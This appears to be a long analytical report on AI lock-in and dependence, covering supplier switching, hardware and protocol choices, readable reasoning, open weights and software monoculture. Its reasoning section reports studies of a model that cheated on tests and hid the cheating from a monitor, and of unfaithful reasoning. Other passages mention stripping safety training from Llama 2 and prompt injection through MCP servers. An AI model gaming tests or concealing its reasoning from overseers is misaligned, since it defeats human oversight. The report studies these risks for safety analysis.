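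The six months is only an estimate, since DoorDash had not tried to stop using the models. It might have overstated the time to discourage Congress from banning them, or understated it to look less dependent on China. Still, the figure is close to the roughly seven months the Pentagon needed, although the Pentagon was changing many systems and DoorDash would be changing one.

The committees' chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are both Republicans who want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The House Select Committee on China announced the findings under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen had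 an obvious interest in making the problem look serious, so the companies' accounts of their own use are better evidence than the conclusions drawn from them.

### Is it like removing Huawei?

In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese AI with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen expect that removing Chinese AI would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions if it spreads the same way.

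The history of that programme only partly supports the comparison. Congress set it up in 2020 but provided only $1.9 billion of the nearly $5 billion in approved costs. Phone companies could claim only about 40% of their costs until Congress covered the gap in December 2024. By then, more than twelve years had passed since the warning, and much of that time had been spent deciding to act and finding the money. The equipment was also slow to replace, because crews had to visit remote towers and install new radios while customers were still using the network. But a small phone company that could not afford the work would have been slow to replace any equipment.

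Changing an AI model doesn't involve any towers, and Airbnb and DoorDash are large companies with their own engineers, so they could presumably pay for the change themselves if they had to make it. The foreword itself says that replacing models "can take months of work", which is closer to DoorDash's estimate than to a warning about years.

The chairmen's argument that AI is harder to find is more persuasive. A radio stays on its tower, and an inspector can read the maker's name on it. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, whose buyers may never learn where the model came from. Payment records don't help either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A company that has to remove every Chinese model may therefore spend longer looking for them than replacing the ones it already knows about. Organisations that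 are changing their cryptography have the same difficulty.

According to the foreword, researchers at a Chinese state academy have described China's approach as a mix of cheap exports and strong ties to Chinese technology that creates lasting dependence. Chinese developers are selling at a loss, with state support. General Electric and Westinghouse similarly sold light-water reactors at a loss in the 1960s to build a market. The foreword adds that under newer licences some big businesses have to agree their own terms with the developer, and that the Chinese government is reported to have thought about limiting foreigners' use of the country's best models.

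These plans would work less well with open-weight models than with reactors. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it, usually under the old licence, when the developer raises the price of the next one. The model will slowly fall behind newer ones, but it will not stop working. If the company replaces it with an American model that runs only on the supplier's computers, it will depend less on China, but the supplier will be able to cut it off, as Anthropic's customers found in June. An American open-weight model would avoid both problems, but the chairmen concede that American developers do not yet offer one with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

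### Hardly anyone went back to working without AI

Hegseth ordered Anthropic to hand over to another provider, and the House chairmen want companies to replace Chinese models with American ones. In both cases, the alternative to one company's AI was another company's AI. On the official account, the Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic within eight months, and DoorDash thinks it could replace its embedded model in six months. These figures are encouraging about *supplier dependence*, at least where the customer has money, good alternative suppliers and time to prepare. Small organisations, or those that lose a supplier overnight, may find it much harder.

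The closest thing to a test of dependence on AI as such came in the spring. An official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's work by hand, such as searching large data sets, with tools like Microsoft Excel. The official thought the whole change wasteful, but the staff could evidently still do the work. Claude reached the classified networks in 2024 at the earliest, so most of them had done the same job without it two or three years before and had had little time to forget how.

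Other work may be much harder to return to people. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the software, so his comparison probably overstates the savings. But if it is even roughly right, a military that lost all such AI would have to find many trained planners or carry out far fewer strikes. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT did not test whether the military still has those planners.

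While the Pentagon was removing Claude, it was also encouraging its staff to use more AI. Toh and Mullins describe its approach to modernising the armed forces as "AI first", with AI spreading into recruiting, logistics and many other functions. In September one official told Vincent that staff must put each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule was meant to make them learn a new skill. New recruits under such a rule may never learn to do the work without AI.

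## Which early design choices in AI are likely to last?

The Pentagon and DoorDash could each decide which AI model to use. But no single customer can change which chips developers design models for, or the format in which AI agents send requests to other software, just as no single website could move the internet to IPv6. Developers made several such choices while the AI industry was young, often for reasons that had little to do with safety. Some will probably last for decades, while others could disappear with the next generation of models.

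### Chips and the models that suit them

Hooker (2020) introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, lost out for decades. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for the enormous number of simple calculations involved. In the 2000s, researchers began to repurpose video-game graphics chips (GPUs), which can do thousands of these calculations at once. Hooker also describes software lotteries. For example, AI researchers long favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules much better than neural networks.

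GPUs in turn favoured the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, because most of its computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do very well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting feedback, in which a design that trains efficiently on available chips attracts more testing, better tools and more money, until its dominance looks inevitable. The paper acknowledges that this history doesn't prove any alternative was better.

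Software strengthens the effect. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Nvidia keeps its lead even where rival chips match its specifications, because developers have built so much on CUDA, the software for programming its GPUs. *Scaling State-Space Models on Multiple GPUs with Tensor Parallelism* (2026) similarly found that most mature systems for running one model across several GPUs were developed around Transformers. Career incentives also help early designs last. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that training, peer review and funding all favour work within established methods. Researchers who have applied for grants will recognise these incentives, but Mabrok's claim that science has almost certainly missed better frameworks is hard to test.

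A rival design called Mamba shows how this pressure works. A Transformer compares each word with the others, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles, which suits phones, robots and other small devices. But Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues found in *The Hyperscale Lottery* (2026) that later versions became less suited to such devices. Mamba-3 quadruples the work of updating the summary at a given width, but halves the model's width to keep its overall size the same, so the updating work doubles.

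In a data centre that serves many users at once, Mamba-3's extra calculations add little time, because the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from its memory. A small device with one user gains nothing from them when it reads a prompt. Geens and colleagues estimate that, on a hypothetical chip, reading a prompt takes 22% longer with Mamba-3 than with Mamba-2 in a model with 880 million parameters, and 48% longer in one with 15 million. Mamba-3's designers also described a version without the change that adds these calculations. A device maker could use that version, but the main line of research has taken a different direction.

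If AI for small devices keeps falling behind, people will depend more on data centres that somebody else controls. A more speculative risk is that a neglected design would have been easier to inspect or control than the Transformer. As with nuclear reactors, nobody can find out without investing much of what the Transformer received in the alternative design.

Nvidia's position has become less secure in 2026. Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its Mythos model had adapted Claude to AMD's chips in about three days, work that had previously taken up to 12 months. However, the three days covered only the stage at which one model reads its input, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026), and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.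 Large orders for AMD's chips are better evidence. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) lists agreements for up to two gigawatts of chips for Anthropic and six each for OpenAI and Meta. But these customers also had financial reasons to choose AMD, which may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and has given OpenAI the right to acquire up to 10% of AMD's stock.

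Google is also challenging Nvidia's CUDA with TorchTPU, according to *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026). But AMD's and Google's chips, like Nvidia's, are built to multiply large tables of numbers, so moving to them reduces dependence on one supplier without giving a very different kind of AI a better chance.

Text diffusion is the best sign that the field can still change direction. Most language models write one word or part of a word at a time. A diffusion model starts with a blank or scrambled passage and refines many words at once. In April 2025, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warned that specialised chips could lock in Transformers and leave text diffusion neglected. Eighteen months later, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) described commercial diffusion systems and judged them "poised to win" the hardware lottery for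 running models. But diffusion is gaining ground because it uses existing chips well, and most of these systems contain a Transformer. A design that needed different chips would find it harder to gain ground.

### How AI agents connect to other software

An AI agent needs a way to find out what a calendar, database or payment system can do, and to send it requests. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. Without a common format, ten AI applications and 100 tools might need 1,000 separate connections. A common format reduces this to 110 adapters, one for each application and tool. MCP also has increasing returns, since more tools attract more applications and vice versa.

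After a year, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had 10,000 active servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, and the kits for building with it were downloaded more than 97 million times a month (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2025). Automated systems can download the same kit many times a day, so the second figure is a poor measure of the number of developers. Support from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, all competitors of Claude, is better evidence of wide adoption.

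In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new body within the Linux Foundation. This body, the Agentic AI Foundation, began with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), and has since added 97 members. A neutral owner makes it harder for one company to turn the standard against its rivals. The same maintainers still run the project, as Anthropic said they would. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other, also moved to the Linux Foundation in 2025.

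Security was added to MCP after people had begun to adopt it. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the designers had in mind one AI application talking to a program on the same computer, where it hardly matters who is making a request. The first version had no rules for authorisation. Companies needed such rules once they put MCP servers online, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes since. The latest version, from July 2026, requires OAuth 2.1, a standard way for users to give a program limited access without sharing their passwords.

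That version also leaves more to individual developers. The security company Akamai warned that the agent's side now holds information about a task's state, which an attacker could alter (SC Media, *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers*, 2026). Kale (2026) likewise argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the job of enforcing security has moved from the protocol to the people who build on it. In August, the maintainers still listed agent identity among their priorities in *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026).

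MCP therefore spread with an agreed way to exchange messages but no settled way to establish which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. Suppose a customer's agent has a second agent pay a bill. If the bank's records show only the customer's name, nobody can tell from those records who made a mistake or which agent to block. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes how even an ordinary task can cross several systems and organisations.

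Old servers endanger even users of new ones, because an attacker can use a compromised server to trick an agent into misusing other tools that the user trusts. If each server independently had a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, an agent connected to ten would face an 18% chance that at least one was. Similarly, email's original 1982 standard did not check who had sent a message, and decades of additions have not stopped forged mail.

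MCP is easier to repair than email was. According to Kale, all four leading development kits supported the July version by the end of its first day. The few companies that own the main AI applications could also refuse to connect to outdated servers, much as browser makers can stop supporting weak encryption. They would lose some tools, and the loss grows as more businesses rely on servers that nobody maintains.

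### Reasoning that people can read

Since late 2024, leading models have worked through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers adopted this *chain of thought* because it improves the answers. People can read it because the models learned from human writing. This is a historical accident by David's definition, since the reasons for the choice had little to do with the readability that now makes chain of thought valuable for safety.

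In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second, weaker model caught far more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped writing about it.

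The written steps can also leave out what influenced the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. But a model can use a hint on an easy question without working anything out, while it may struggle to carry out a long and difficult plan without writing some of it down. Readable reasoning is therefore probably more useful against elaborate misbehaviour than against small biases.

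Developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning if they train it to produce reasoning that looks good, as in Baker's experiment, or reward only correct answers for so long that the text drifts into a private shorthand. They might also adopt designs that reason in something other than words. In December 2024, researchers at Meta showed a model that passes strings of numbers from one step to the next. Diffusion could have a similar effect, because *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* lists as an advantage that a model can improve its answer by refining it for longer, without writing more text. People could still read the intermediate drafts, but the drafts might not contain an argument.

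Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity in a joint paper in July 2025. They urged developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider the result when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. These recommendations were not binding. Baker and colleagues had already suggested that developers might have to accept somewhat weaker models to keep the reasoning informative.

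Having AI systems reason in readable text is difficult to sustain in a competitive market. Customers pay for good answers, and most of them never read the reasoning. A company that found a cheaper way for its systems to reason without words would keep the savings, while everyone would share the risk from weaker oversight. Almost nothing in the market reinforces the use of readable text, except that programmers find it useful for tracking down errors.

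### Published and private weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. In late 2023, Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022. The company Runway removed the model from its public page in August 2024, but by then people had made many copies, and others soon put it back online.

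The developer also can't rely on built-in safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If someone finds a new danger in a published model, the developer can offer a corrected version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one have no reason to install it.

A company that keeps its weights private can correct or withdraw the model and watch for misuse. But its customers must accept whatever it decides, or whatever a government orders it to do, as Anthropic's users learned in June 2026. Private weights are only as secure as the computers that hold them, and if a thief published them, the release would be as permanent as one the company chose to make.

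Publishing a model cannot be undone, whereas a company that holds one back can still publish it later. This is a reason to test a model thoroughly before its release, but not a reason to publish nothing. While a model is held back, outside researchers learn less and customers stay more dependent on a few suppliers. For a weak model, these drawbacks may well outweigh the small danger of releasing it.

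Published models remain hazardous after they become obsolete and most users move on. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon today could help just as much in twenty years, on cheaper computers. Governments and developers can still choose differently about publishing future models, or build better defences against those already published.

### Programming languages and libraries

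Coding models are trained on existing programs, so they are best at using popular tools. In 2025 Lukas Twist and colleagues asked eight models to begin projects in which speed mattered and Python was a poor fit. The models used Python 58% of the time and never used Rust, a faster language that also prevents many of the memory errors that cause serious security flaws. They also added well-known libraries (collections of ready-made code) to programs that did not need them.

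Early choices of programming language could become locked in as in Arthur's model, but more strongly. The more programs people write in a language, the more examples the next AI model learns from, and the better its advice on that language becomes. In Arthur's model, half the buyers initially prefer the other technology, but much of that variety disappears when millions of programmers accept the suggestions of a few AI models. A new encryption library that prevents common mistakes might then attract few users because no model has been trained on enough examples of it.

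Other evidence, however, suggests that AI can help newer tools displace established ones. In August 2025 TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitHub suggested that the rise of AI-written code was part of the reason, because TypeScript checks programs for certain errors before they run, which catches many of the mistakes AI makes. In early 2026 the research group Amplifying tested which tools Claude's coding agent picked, and found that newer models often picked newer tools. For one database task, an older model mostly chose the established Prisma, while the latest model chose the newer Drizzle.

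Studies have shown that coding models favour established tools, but nobody has measured whether this delays the adoption of safer ones overall. AI companies can change the preference by training on different examples, and users can paste a new library's instructions into the prompt. Programmers who accept whatever the model suggests will still get the tools its training happened to favour. AI can also translate old programs, and the American defence research agency DARPA has a programme to convert code automatically from C, a language prone to memory errors, into Rust.

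### Buildings, power and chips

AI companies' investments have very different lifespans. The Lowy Institute notes that data-centre buildings and power systems stay useful for a long time, while the computers inside them may become uncompetitive within a few years. Large technology companies typically depreciate servers over five or six years and buildings over several decades. AMD plans a new generation of its largest system every year, according to Fierce Network. By contrast, Microsoft signed a 20-year contract in 2024 for electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

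Because AI chips are short-lived, companies regularly get a chance to change course. If a safer kind of AI needed different hardware, companies could adopt it when they next replaced their chips, without scrapping equipment that had decades of use left. Data center buildings are also somewhat adaptable, since they can house another company's chips and much of their power supply would be useful for other purposes.

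The long-lived part of the investment locks in pressure to keep using AI on a large scale. Companies that have borrowed to build need their data centres to stay busy, as the Lowy Institute notes. Lenders, power companies and towns that collect taxes from a site would lose money if a government slowed AI down. Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. By that test, a large data centre can become infrastructure for the local economy even if nobody there uses AI.

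A financial crash would not necessarily undo this. Railway booms and the optical fibre boom of the late 1990s ruined many investors, but the tracks and cables stayed in use. Somebody who buys a bankrupt data centre cheaply has only the running costs to cover, and may be able to charge less for AI than before.

### How long each choice might last

Any ranking of these choices by durability is a judgement, since most of them are less than ten years old.

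| Rank | Choice | Likely lifespan | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishing a particular model's weights | Permanent | Nobody can find and delete every copy |
| 2 | Data-centre buildings and power supply | 20 to 40 years or more | They are cheap to keep running once somebody has paid for them |
| 3 | Established programming languages | Decades in existing systems | Old programs keep working, and their owners put off replacing them |
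| 4 | MCP or a compatible successor | Ten years or more, with changing security rules | Applications and tools each need the other to support it |
| 5 | Chips and models that rely on multiplying large tables of numbers | Around ten years | Every large chip supplier has invested in them |
| 6 | Nvidia's advantage from CUDA | A few years | AI can now do much of the work of moving to other chips |
| 7 | Readable reasoning | Could end with any new generation of models | Customers do not pay for it |

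The top two choices are the most likely to keep their rank, because better AI doesn't shorten their lifespans. The choices in the middle consist largely of software or design knowledge, which AI is making cheaper to replace. If AI systems can one day rewrite most of the world's programs safely, the third and fourth choices could fall below the fifth, since new kinds of chips would still need factories. Programming languages rank above MCP mainly because COBOL has lasted more than sixty years, while MCP has lasted two.

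Readable reasoning ranks last in the table, even though it helps people oversee AI more than any other choice there. Developers can keep it for now without giving up much. Getting it back would be harder, because once competitors had found something faster, a company that returned to written reasoning would have to sell a slower or weaker model than theirs.

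## Could dependence on shared software cause a collapse without recovery?

One way lock-in could lead to existential catastrophe is through monoculture. If many users rely on the same software, a fault in it could stop so much at once that society cannot rebuild. An imaginary supermarket chain illustrates how this might happen.

In one hypothetical case, a supermarket chain uses AI to predict its sales so accurately that it can close most of its warehouses and keep three days of food instead of three weeks. Its deliveries depend on fuel, phone networks and banks, which all need electricity, and the electricity company needs phones and fuel to repair its lines. All these companies use AI agents built on the same model. An attacker's message, passed from agent to agent, makes every copy of the model malfunction. The engineers who would normally repair the damage rely on that model too, and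 the people who could do the work by hand have retired, so the shops run out of food before any of the systems work again.

Each step toward a collapse without recovery needs its own evidence, because a fault that spreads everywhere may still be easy to repair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore treats the first failure, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover as separate claims.

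### Ten services and one fault

Suppose that ten services, such as electricity, water and banking, each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, whether the services use separate software or the same software. But the failures are distributed very differently:

| | Separate software, independent failures | Shared software, one common cause |
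|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one service fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |

When systems run separate software, one of them fails about once a decade. Shared software fails only about once a century on average, but every system that relies on it then fails at the same time. People could easily mistake shared software for the safer arrangement because its failures are rarer.

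Most real systems fall between these two extremes. If only a tenth of each service's failures came from a common cause, the chance of losing all ten in a year would be about 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the chance with a fully shared cause, but 10¹⁷ times the chance with independent failures.

Separate software helps only if the services can work without each other. If each of the ten services needs the other nine, any single failure stops them all. All ten then stop in 9.6% of years with separate software, compared with 1% with shared software. Preventing a collapse therefore requires making services less dependent on each other as well as diversifying their software.

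### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The paper extends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A nuclear bomb that anybody could make at home might be a black ball. Bostrom thinks that humanity may eventually draw one, and that only much stronger policing and global governance would then prevent devastation.

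In Manheim's version, useful inventions accumulate, each relying on earlier ones, until the whole structure can collapse, even if no single invention is catastrophic by itself. Policing would not help, because nobody needs to intend harm. Manheim recommends directing more research towards technologies that make society resilient, though global governance and limits on development might also help.

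Manheim gives three conditions for a collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler systems, for example because they have scrapped the old equipment and lost the skills. Failures must be rare enough that society has built far more than it can maintain or replace by the time a serious one occurs. And failures must either set each other off or share a cause. Shared causes can be hard to see in advance. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

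Companies also have too little reason to prevent such failures. Suppose a company worth €100 million could cause €1 billion of damage by failing. Its owners can lose only €100 million, so they will spend less on safety than everyone else would want. Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety may even make a collapse worse, because it makes small failures rarer and lets complexity grow for longer before a large one.

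The claim of near certainty is less informative than it sounds, because even a steady risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to 99% over about 4,600 years. The important claim is that the risk grows, and Manheim accepts that it might not. For instance, the argument assumes that hidden weaknesses will stay hard to find, but AI is already very good at finding them, as the 2026 discovery of weaknesses in cryptography suggests. If defenders can find and repair faults faster than new software introduces them, systems could become less fragile even as they grow more complex.

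### Tight coupling

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island prompted the sociologist Charles Perrow to write *Normal Accidents* (1984), which examines how small faults become disasters. In a system with *tight coupling*, each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and no easy way to pause or substitute something else. In a chemical plant, for example, a pump that stops may cause a dangerous rise in pressure within minutes. A university is loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the class can wait until next week.

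Perrow thought tight coupling was most dangerous in systems whose parts also affect each other in ways that operators cannot foresee. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because no amount of care would prevent all of them, and he thought extra safety devices could make the systems more confusing. Other researchers reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. However, the people who operate them train constantly, which is harder to arrange when software normally runs a system without people.

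AI agents can make organisations more tightly coupled. When a clerk has to approve each payment, a faulty instruction may sit in a queue until somebody questions it. An agent can act on it within seconds and pass the result to another company's agent. Waiting for the clerk slowed payments, but it also gave people time to stop the error.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of 19 July 2024 is a test case for how quickly a fault in shared software can spread and how quickly people can repair it. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent a routine update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st item of data where the program had supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item,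 so the program never had to read it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then the update had reached about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put at less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because so many essential organisations used Falcon. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* estimates that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Health care companies bore $1.94 billion of this, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, and insurance covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the total.

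*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, detected by checking which of their online services responded. Some of these hospitals would have had trouble that day anyway, but outages in one kind of connection to patient records rose to 128, from an average of six a day during the previous two weeks. Of the hospital services whose recovery the researchers timed, about 58% were back within six hours, while 8% were down for more than two days.

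The update had spread automatically, but repairs often required someone to go to each computer, because a machine that keeps crashing cannot reliably download a fix. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. More than 97% of installations of the affected type were online by 24 July, and about 99% were by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike now sends such updates out in stages. If it had sent the faulty one to 1% of the same machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Attackers can use the delay in security updates, but staging reduces the coupling between machines that made the outage so large.

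The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence that one fault can spread across many industries within minutes. It is much weaker evidence that repair could fail, because more than 99% of Windows machines, every Mac, and the phones and electricity that the repair crews needed still worked. CrowdStrike itself was also operating normally.

Repair came closer to failing in Facebook's outage of October 2021. A faulty command cut its data centres off from the internet and disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to find the problem. They had to go to the data centres in person, where security precautions slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours. After attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Both repairs depended on people who could still reach the equipment and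 knew how to work it.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using several AI companies protects society from a shared fault only if their models fail on different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases where two models were both wrong, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer:

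| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents in financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies had more closely related errors than two weak models from the same company.

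Models may agree on a wrong answer because the question contains a misleading option that would fool almost anybody, not because they think alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data and allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer. Most of the unexplained agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they found that this method can hide a real monoculture, because if every model has the same gap in its knowledge, questions about that subject look difficult. They could not tell which explanation was right.

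A hospital's backup model offers no protection when it gives the same wrong answer as the main one, whatever the cause. The cause does matter when the hospital decides how to respond. Experienced staff can catch an error that comes from a gap in the models' training, but they may be no better than the models at a question that is hard for everyone.

Forecasting errors are even harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 questions. But forecasters who work independently will also miss in the same direction when something unexpected happens, so much of this correlation would exist without any monoculture.

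Engineers can reduce the risk from software faults by running several versions of a program and accepting the majority's answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested this approach with 48 working versions, all written by AI agents, of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. At least two versions failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. Related failures are not peculiar to AI, since a 1986 experiment also found them among human programmers working on the same task.

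In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among five versions of a program on 224 programming problems. Voting raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, that share was below 30%. A second supplier is therefore worth having, but it provides less protection than a fully independent one would.

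Voting can even reduce accuracy when it includes weak models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

Different models may also run on the same computers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google control about two thirds of the world market for cloud computing, according to Just Security's *Our Lives Depend on the Cloud. Now What?* A company that buys AI from two suppliers may lose both when one data centre fails.

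None of these tests involved AI running a power grid or a bank, and a collapse would require more than a tendency to make the same mistakes. Everyone would have to meet the same difficult case at about the same time, perhaps because of a date, a market shock or an attack that spreads between agents. If companies meet it on different days, the others can help each one recover. Unlike a field of identical crops, shared software can also be fixed with one correction that reaches every copy within hours. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is mainly about hiring, rightly warns against settling the matter with a quick comparison to farming.

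### Would the survivors recover?

Even a worldwide software failure would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. In an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction within about a generation. Collapse here means that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial food, water, power and government, stop working for more than six months.

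| Deaths in the initial catastrophe | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and a temporary change in climate | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. Survivors could live on stored goods while they learned to grow food, and between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Survivors would also be scattered across regions with different conditions. If eight million survivors lived in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

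This calculation assumes that each group survives or dies out independently of the others, the same assumption behind the 1 in 10²⁰ chance of ten separate services failing together. Rodriguez acknowledges that a common threat would raise the risk. A virus or a long, dark winter could reach every group, but broken software probably wouldn't, because it would hardly affect a village that grows its own food with hand tools.

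A software failure would also leave fields, buildings and machines intact. In Rodriguez's mildest case, half of humanity has died and the remaining stores last the survivors between one and ten years. A software failure might be worse in one respect, because if nobody had died at the start, the same stores would have to feed twice as many people. Hunger could then kill an enormous number of people, but still far from everyone.

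These estimates are rough. Rodriguez spent five to ten hours on the section on surviving without food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. Some evidence also points the other way. The crew of John Franklin's Arctic expedition in the 1840s starved in a region where the Inuit lived well, because they lacked local skills. This suggests that many city dwellers would die, but that people with the right knowledge could survive.

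Humanity could survive a collapse without civilisation recovering. In a chapter on recovery and existential risk in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. Belfield is more concerned that the political and ethical systems dominating the rebuilt world might be worse than today's.

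### What would have to fail

Recovery would be impossible only if something stopped every surviving group from rebuilding for as long as people existed. A shortage of fuel might slow them down, because the first industrial societies burned coal that was easy to reach, and much of that coal is gone. But survivors would have scrap metal, tools and printed books, and they could take centuries to rebuild. The population might also fail to recover if people kept having few children. Software causes neither obstacle, although people who had stored all their technical knowledge on computers would lose more of it.

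Past recoveries usually had help from places that had escaped the damage. Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in 1945, regained its population within roughly a decade, but the rest of Japan could send workers and materials. A worldwide failure would leave nobody outside to send help. Even so, one region that had kept its older equipment, or had never bought the newer kind, could help the others begin to recover.

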